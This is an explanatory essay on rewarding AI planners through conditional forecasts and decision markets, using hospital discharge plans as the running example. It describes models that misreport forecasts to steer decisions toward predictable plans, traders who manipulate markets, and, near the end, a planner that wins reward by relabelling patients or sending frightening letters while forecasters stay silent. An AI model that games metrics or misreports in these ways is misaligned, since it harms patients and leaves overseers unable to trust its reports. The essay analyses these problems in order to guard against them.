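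A model trained for accuracy may also learn to steer the hospital towards predictable plans. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with the logarithmic score. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 25% chance. If the model reports both chances accurately, the hospital picks A and the model's expected score is about −0.69. If the model instead reports A's chance as 20%, the hospital picks B, and the expected score rises to about −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. A planner trained on such forecasts would learn to write predictable plans rather than good ones.

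Hudson's solution is to have two models compete, with each paid its own score minus the other's. The hospital judges each plan by the higher of the two forecasts. Suppose the true chances are again 60% for A and 10% for B, scores use squared error, and one model forecasts truthfully. If the other forecasts 5% for A, the hospital still has the 60% forecast and picks A, so the inaccurate model scores 0.30 lower on average. If it forecasts 90% for B, the hospital picks B and the inaccurate model scores 0.64 lower on average. A model no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a predictable plan, because that raises both scores equally.

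Hudson proved that with this arrangement, the hospital can always choose the best plan without a lottery. Among rules that treat all plans, results and forecasters alike, only this kind of head-to-head competition works. But the models still have little reason to be accurate about rejected plans. For training a planner, Hudson therefore adds a lottery limited to plans the decision-maker would be willing to carry out, so disastrous plans have no chance of being chosen. The models then have a reason to be honest about every plan in the lottery.

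The proof assumes that both models estimate the chances correctly. If they don't, Othman and Sandholm's manipulation can work again. Suppose one model correctly estimates the chances at 80% for A and 75% for B, while its rival estimates 80% and 30%. If the first model reports 81% for B, the hospital picks B and the model outscores its rival by about 0.20.

This didn't cause visible trouble in Hudson's experiments, which used an artificial problem with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Two slightly different versions of one network competed and became more accurate about all the actions. A network without competition got better at predicting the results of whatever the decision-maker chose but worse overall, and the quality of the decisions stopped improving. Competition also removed most of the steering from a network that had already learned it. Two versions of one network probably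 disagree much less than two well-informed rivals would, so the experiments were a mild test of the assumption.

Reciprocal scoring has a serious weakness when the forecasters are similar models. A model misled by a plan's persuasive wording can correctly predict that its copy will make the same mistaken forecast, and both will receive full marks. Forecasters from different developers should share fewer errors, but the authority would still need real results to find the errors they do share.

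The authority may also want to know whether a rival AI planner would do better than its current one, even though it never carries out the rival's advice. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies tests that score each decision, the rival's advice and the observed result together, then average the scores over time. If both planners commit to their choices at the same time, such a test can eventually identify the better-informed one. If one planner sees the other's choice before making its own, no such test works in general, but one can work for a simple choice between accepting and rejecting a risky project, as long as the rival gives its advice first.

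Even a successful test can lead to worse decisions for patients, because the current planner may choose what helps it pass instead of what helps them. Babichenko proved that with two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed planner and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Tossing a coin between the options also guarantees half. The result assumes that winning the test is the planners' only goal, so an authority that wants to compare them should not reward them only for winning.

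## Do conditional forecasts show what a plan would cause?

An honest conditional forecast can still make a useless plan look good. It predicts outcomes at hospitals that adopt the plan, and those hospitals may differ from the rest in ways the plan didn't cause.

Suppose half of all hospitals are already improving and each have an 80% chance of reaching a target score, while the other half are struggling and each have a 40% chance. The AI system writes a glossy plan that has no effect on scores but appeals to confident managers, so only the improving hospitals adopt it. It also writes a nursing plan that raises a struggling hospital's chance by 15 percentage points, and only the struggling hospitals adopt it.

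| Plan | Success where hospitals adopt it | Success elsewhere | Real effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy plan | 80% | 40% | None |
| Nursing plan | 55% | 80% | +15 points |

Even if a forecaster predicts all four success rates correctly, basing the reward on the forecast for adopters gives the useless glossy plan 80 and the useful nursing plan 55. Subtracting the success rate at hospitals that did not adopt the plan makes the error larger, because the glossy plan then seems to add 40 points and the nursing plan to remove 25. Training would teach the system to write plans that appeal to hospitals that will do well anyway.

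Statisticians distinguish two quantities here:

P(success | adopted) and P(success | do(adopted))

P(success | adopted) is the chance of success at a hospital that turns out to have adopted the plan. P(success | do(adopted)) is the chance if somebody makes a hospital adopt it, whatever state the hospital is in. For the glossy plan, the conditional chance is 80%, but making every hospital adopt it would give an average chance of 60%, the same as doing nothing.

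### The dispute over futarchy

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, calls their use in government "futarchy". He has discussed this problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias", and his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* listed it as a difficulty. A 2015 essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described a society that makes a wrong decision because of this bias.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that the problem makes such markets unfit to choose between actions. Suppose firing Elon Musk would slightly help Tesla, but traders have heard rumours that the chair of Tesla's board wants to ruin him. Firing him would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair may do further damage, so traders would predict a lower share price if Musk is fired.

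Hanson's usual answer is to let the market make the decision, so that nobody's private motives affect it. Dynomight replied with an example about two coins. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it's heads.

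Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to find out the truth about coin B should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, actually set up this market. Bailey promised in the rules to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

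Dynomight then designed a version in which the bias could last until the decision. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The closing and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If q is the chance that B always lands heads, its price U should be

U = ½q + ½[q + (1 − q)U], which gives U = 2q / (1 + q)

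The first half of the sum covers an early close, when the organiser flips B. The second half covers an early revelation, after which a contract pays $1 if B lands heads and refunds U if it doesn't. If q is 0.59, B's contract costs about 74 cents, so the organiser flips the wrong coin after an early close. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B's chance of heads were 45%, its contract would still cost 62 cents, more than A's, and the organiser would still flip B.

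In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both markets give badly biased prices, but objected that both follow an avoidable sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. He advised against this. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each time it might be made, with "wait" as a third option.

Both writers therefore accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often real decisions can avoid this sequence. One reader of Dynomight's essay added that nobody should push a coin into the lead unless they think it deserves to win, because at that point they can no longer infer from its price that somebody else has studied it. Dynomight accepted this for a person who knows they will trade last, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

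Dynomight also proved that if a market cancels bets below some price, no payout formula makes traders always bid their true beliefs. No result can test beliefs about the cancelled cases, just as none can test beliefs about a plan that the hospital will never carry out. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like any other correlation.

### Which remedies work?

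The most reliable remedy is to assign plans at random. If a coin toss decides which hospitals get the glossy plan, both groups have the same mix of improving and struggling hospitals, and the success rate is 60% in each.

Carrying out plans at random is expensive, so Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that an organisation should randomly reject about 5% of its planned changes. Skipping a good change usually costs less than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be limited to the random decisions, and the hospital example suggests that they would. If 5% of the improving hospitals lose the glossy plan by lottery, they join a much larger group of struggling ones, and the success rate without the plan rises only from 40% to 42%. A separate forecast for the hospitals that lost the lottery would be 80%, the same as for the improving hospitals that kept the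 plan, which shows that the plan does nothing.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* extends this idea by having the organiser cancel 99.9% of markets, whose prices can then be used to make decisions. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever choice would be the best news.) In the other 0.1%, the organiser chooses at random and pays the traders. Since traders are paid only when the choice is random, the prices should estimate what each choice causes.

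Traders won't study a plan for a 0.1% chance of a small profit, so a $10,000 subsidy would have to be raised to $10 million, paid only if the market counts. The essay argues that an insurer could cover this for little more than $10,000. Several readers doubted that traders would lock up money in markets that almost never pay when they could earn safe interest on government bonds.

An easier remedy is to base the decision only on information that the forecasters also have. If they know which hospital is choosing and that it is already improving, they will forecast 80% with or without the glossy plan. Hanson would also let people with inside knowledge trade, so that the price reflects what they know. This depends on insiders wanting to share their knowledge, and a hospital director may have reasons not to.

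Deciding immediately after the forecast also helps, because it leaves no time for new information to affect the choice. An AI planner can be rewarded within seconds of a forecast. The hospital's decision takes longer. If its board spends a month discussing the plan with staff, forecasters have to guess what the board will learn.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that traders can create the bias themselves, even when the market makes the decision. In its example, the market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders who believe that a country builds such things only in good times will expect good times if the market approves the bull.

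For a hospital version, suppose good and bad years are equally likely, with scores of 70 and 50, and that a marble lobby would lower the score by 2. If the market approves the lobby in 80% of good years and 20% of bad ones, the expected scores are

approved: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 64

rejected: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The lobby looks ten points better than no lobby. If a coin toss settles the decision 5% of the time, this false advantage falls only to 9.4 points. To remove it, a coin toss would have to settle the decision more than 83% of the time.

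The argument assumes that approval reveals something about the coming year that traders can't already see. Just before an immediate decision, everyone can see the prices, so approval should tell them little new. But a false belief about rejection could survive even then, because if the market always approves lobbies, nobody finds out what happens when it rejects one.

The essay's real-world evidence is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Features that traded at low or middling prices did worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders assumed Ford would test only features with some hidden merit. But Ford later told the researchers that some of the features had never reached customers, and that it may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero. That could explain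 the pattern without any such assumption.

### Forecasters who care which plan wins

None of these remedies stops a forecaster from misreporting to help a particular plan win. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misreports the odds that a candidate will take another job, to help a favourite. A company that sells admissions software would have a similar reason to bid up any hospital plan that uses it.

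*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested a milder form of the problem. Traders in the experiment had no stake in the decision but could sometimes earn more by steering it. Each of two urns held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. The traders knew the exact numbers and bet on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. The market's operator was a computer program whose goal was to get a black ball, but it was not given the contents of the urns.

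Like the expert who lied about plan A in the previous section, a trader could sometimes profit by pushing the better urn's price below the worse one's. On average, this paid about five times as much as honest trading. The trading screen showed the expected payout in each market, and nearly half the recruits were excluded for failing a test on the rules.

In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds, each under one of four rules:

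| Rule | Worse urn had the higher price | Program drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| Pick an urn at random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery that favours the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Pick the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

People manipulated prices when it paid, but not very much. When they had a reason to, the combined error in the two prices was about six points higher under the last two rules than the roughly 33 points when the program drew from both urns. The lottery didn't reduce manipulation, and its randomness led to far more bad choices. However, the theory in the previous section requires larger payments for unlikely choices, which the lottery doesn't appear to have included, so it wasn't a full test of that remedy.

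In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the program picked either at random or by the higher price. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it, but their estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The estimated effect on the price error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could have been an increase as large as the one among people trading alone.

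The results may also overstate how well markets made up of AI models would perform. Teschner and colleagues admit that they felt tempted to trade honestly during trial runs, even though they knew how to manipulate the market. A model trained only to maximise its payments may have no such inclination.

The evidence on traders with a stake outside the market is mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in 2006 that manipulators couldn't make prices less accurate, but Deck, Lin and Porter found in 2013 that manipulators could fool people who relied on the prices. Having many well-funded traders seems to offer some protection, because they can profit from a false price. But few people are likely to trade on one hospital's discharge plan.

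Markets that are rarely settled may be especially easy to manipulate. Suppose a health authority settles one market in 100, choosing randomly between two suppliers. In the other 99 cases, it buys from the supplier with the higher market price 80% of the time. If the contract is worth £1 million, a supplier that keeps its market price higher expects to gain £792,000 and loses money on its bad bets only 0.5% of the time. It could lose £158 million each time that happens and still break even on average. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* works through a similar case.

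The calculation assumes that nobody bets against the supplier. Readers defending the 99.9% scheme replied that larger subsidies would attract larger opposing bets, so manipulation would cost as much on average as in an ordinary market. This is true only if honest traders can raise enough money to place those bets for such a small chance of payment.

The timing of the decision also matters. The American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes, found that traders distorted prices just before its monthly deadline, so it switched to an unannounced closing time on the final day. A hospital could announce the day of its decision but keep the exact time secret, and release no new information that day.

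### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can also come true because people believe it. Suppose a hospital publishes the forecast for its discharge plan, and nurses stay only if the forecast gives the plan at least a 50% chance of success. The plan has a 60% chance if they stay and a 10% chance if they leave. A published forecast of either 60% or 10% would then be accurate.

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an accurate forecast of 60% and 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10%, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by causing the plan to fail. In other cases, no published forecast can be accurate. For example, a forecast of at least 50% might make staff complacent and lower the chance of success to 30%, while a lower forecast might make them work harder and raise it to 70%.

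*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that conditional forecasts avoid this problem if they affect the result only through the action people take, because a correct forecast is then guaranteed to exist. A forecast that scares away the nurses as well as influencing the board's choice of plan doesn't meet this condition, but the hospital could fix that by keeping the forecast from the nurses.

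Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may score better by giving a false one. In a deliberately odd example, a board keeps usual care unless the forecast for usual care is at least 50% and the forecast for a new plan is at most 77.5%. The true chances are 25% for usual care and 80% for the new plan. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the board keeps usual care and the expected penalty is 0.1875. If the forecaster reports 50% and 77.5% instead, the board adopts the new plan and the expected penalty falls to about 0.161. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary proper scoring rule reliably makes the truth the single best report in such settings.

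One of their solutions is to remove the part of the penalty that comes from luck. If f is the forecast and p the true chance, this leaves (f − p)², which is zero for the honest forecaster and about 0.0006 for the dishonest one. Nobody knows p, but two hospitals that carry out the same plan after the same forecast can provide an estimate. If y₁ and y₂ are their results, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

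(f − y₁)(f − y₂)

equals (f − p)² on average, provided the two results are independent. A single hospital has only one result, so it can't use this score.

The score still doesn't reward accuracy about actions that never happen. Boeken and colleagues therefore require "full support", meaning that every action keeps some chance of happening whatever the forecast. Training on this score then produces correct forecasts for every action, and further retraining doesn't change them. Decision markets need a lottery over actions for the same reason.

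Hudson would instead have two models compete, each rewarded with its own score minus the other's. Competition could also help in the nurse example. Suppose the hospital shows the nurses only the higher of two forecasts. If both models forecast 10%, either can switch to 60%, keep the nurses, and outscore the other by 0.25 on average. If both forecast 60%, a model that switches to 10% scores 0.25 less than the other on average. In Hudson's experiments, competition removed learned steering faster and more completely than taking away the reward for steering did.

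Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the payment rules for a single expert, objected that the hospital could more simply split the job between two models. One recommends a plan and earns a share of its result, while the other forecasts that result under a proper scoring rule. Both then have an incentive to be honest even if they have different information, a case Hudson's proof doesn't cover.

An advantage of the competition is that nobody needs to put a value on the result to reward the models. Oesterheld replied that valuing one observed result is easier than comparing long lists of possible results for every plan, and gives the models less opportunity to mislead people. But he accepted that competition suits a wider range of preferences, such as a hospital's wish to avoid the worst outcomes even if that lowers the average.

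The simpler design has two drawbacks for a hospital. The model that recommends plans gains from relabelling, as would any expert with a stake in the result, and only one plan's forecast is available for training.

### When an accurate market rewards the trick

Suppose a market avoids selection, manipulation and self-fulfilling forecasts, and predicts each plan's recorded score perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewarding an AI system by the market price would bring back the multi-step hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. Traders who foresee that a plan will involve relabeling patients in month nine bid its price up to 80, and the system earns that reward in month two.

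Improving the market makes this worse, because it brings the reward closer to the recorded score, and so closer to an outcome reward. The traders have no reason to explain the price, since warning the hospital would destroy their profit. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should reflect consequences a trusted person can imagine and endorse. Someone who relies on a more capable predictor has to ask whether it has any reason to report a problem.

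Asking the market about a better-defined result helps with the tricks that the new definition covers. The last row of this table subtracts five points for each extra death at home per 1,000 patients:

| Question for the market | Honest plan | Relabelling plan | Frightening letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What score will the hospital record? | 65 | 80 | 75 |
| What score will independent auditors find in the original notes? | 65 | 60 | 75 |
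| What will the auditors' score be after the deduction for deaths? | 65 | 60 | 60 |

The honest plan wins only under the last question, and the hospital had to know about the letters to write that question. Even then, a plan that sends returning patients to a different hospital could still beat the honest one. The auditors must also be able to measure whatever the question mentions, so it can't cover harms that appear after the market pays out.

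The hospital could use the market as an alarm instead of a reward. If its own evaluators expect the relabelling plan to score 60 and the market price is 80, somebody knows something they don't. It may be a trick or a good idea they undervalued, and the hospital should find out which before it approves the plan.
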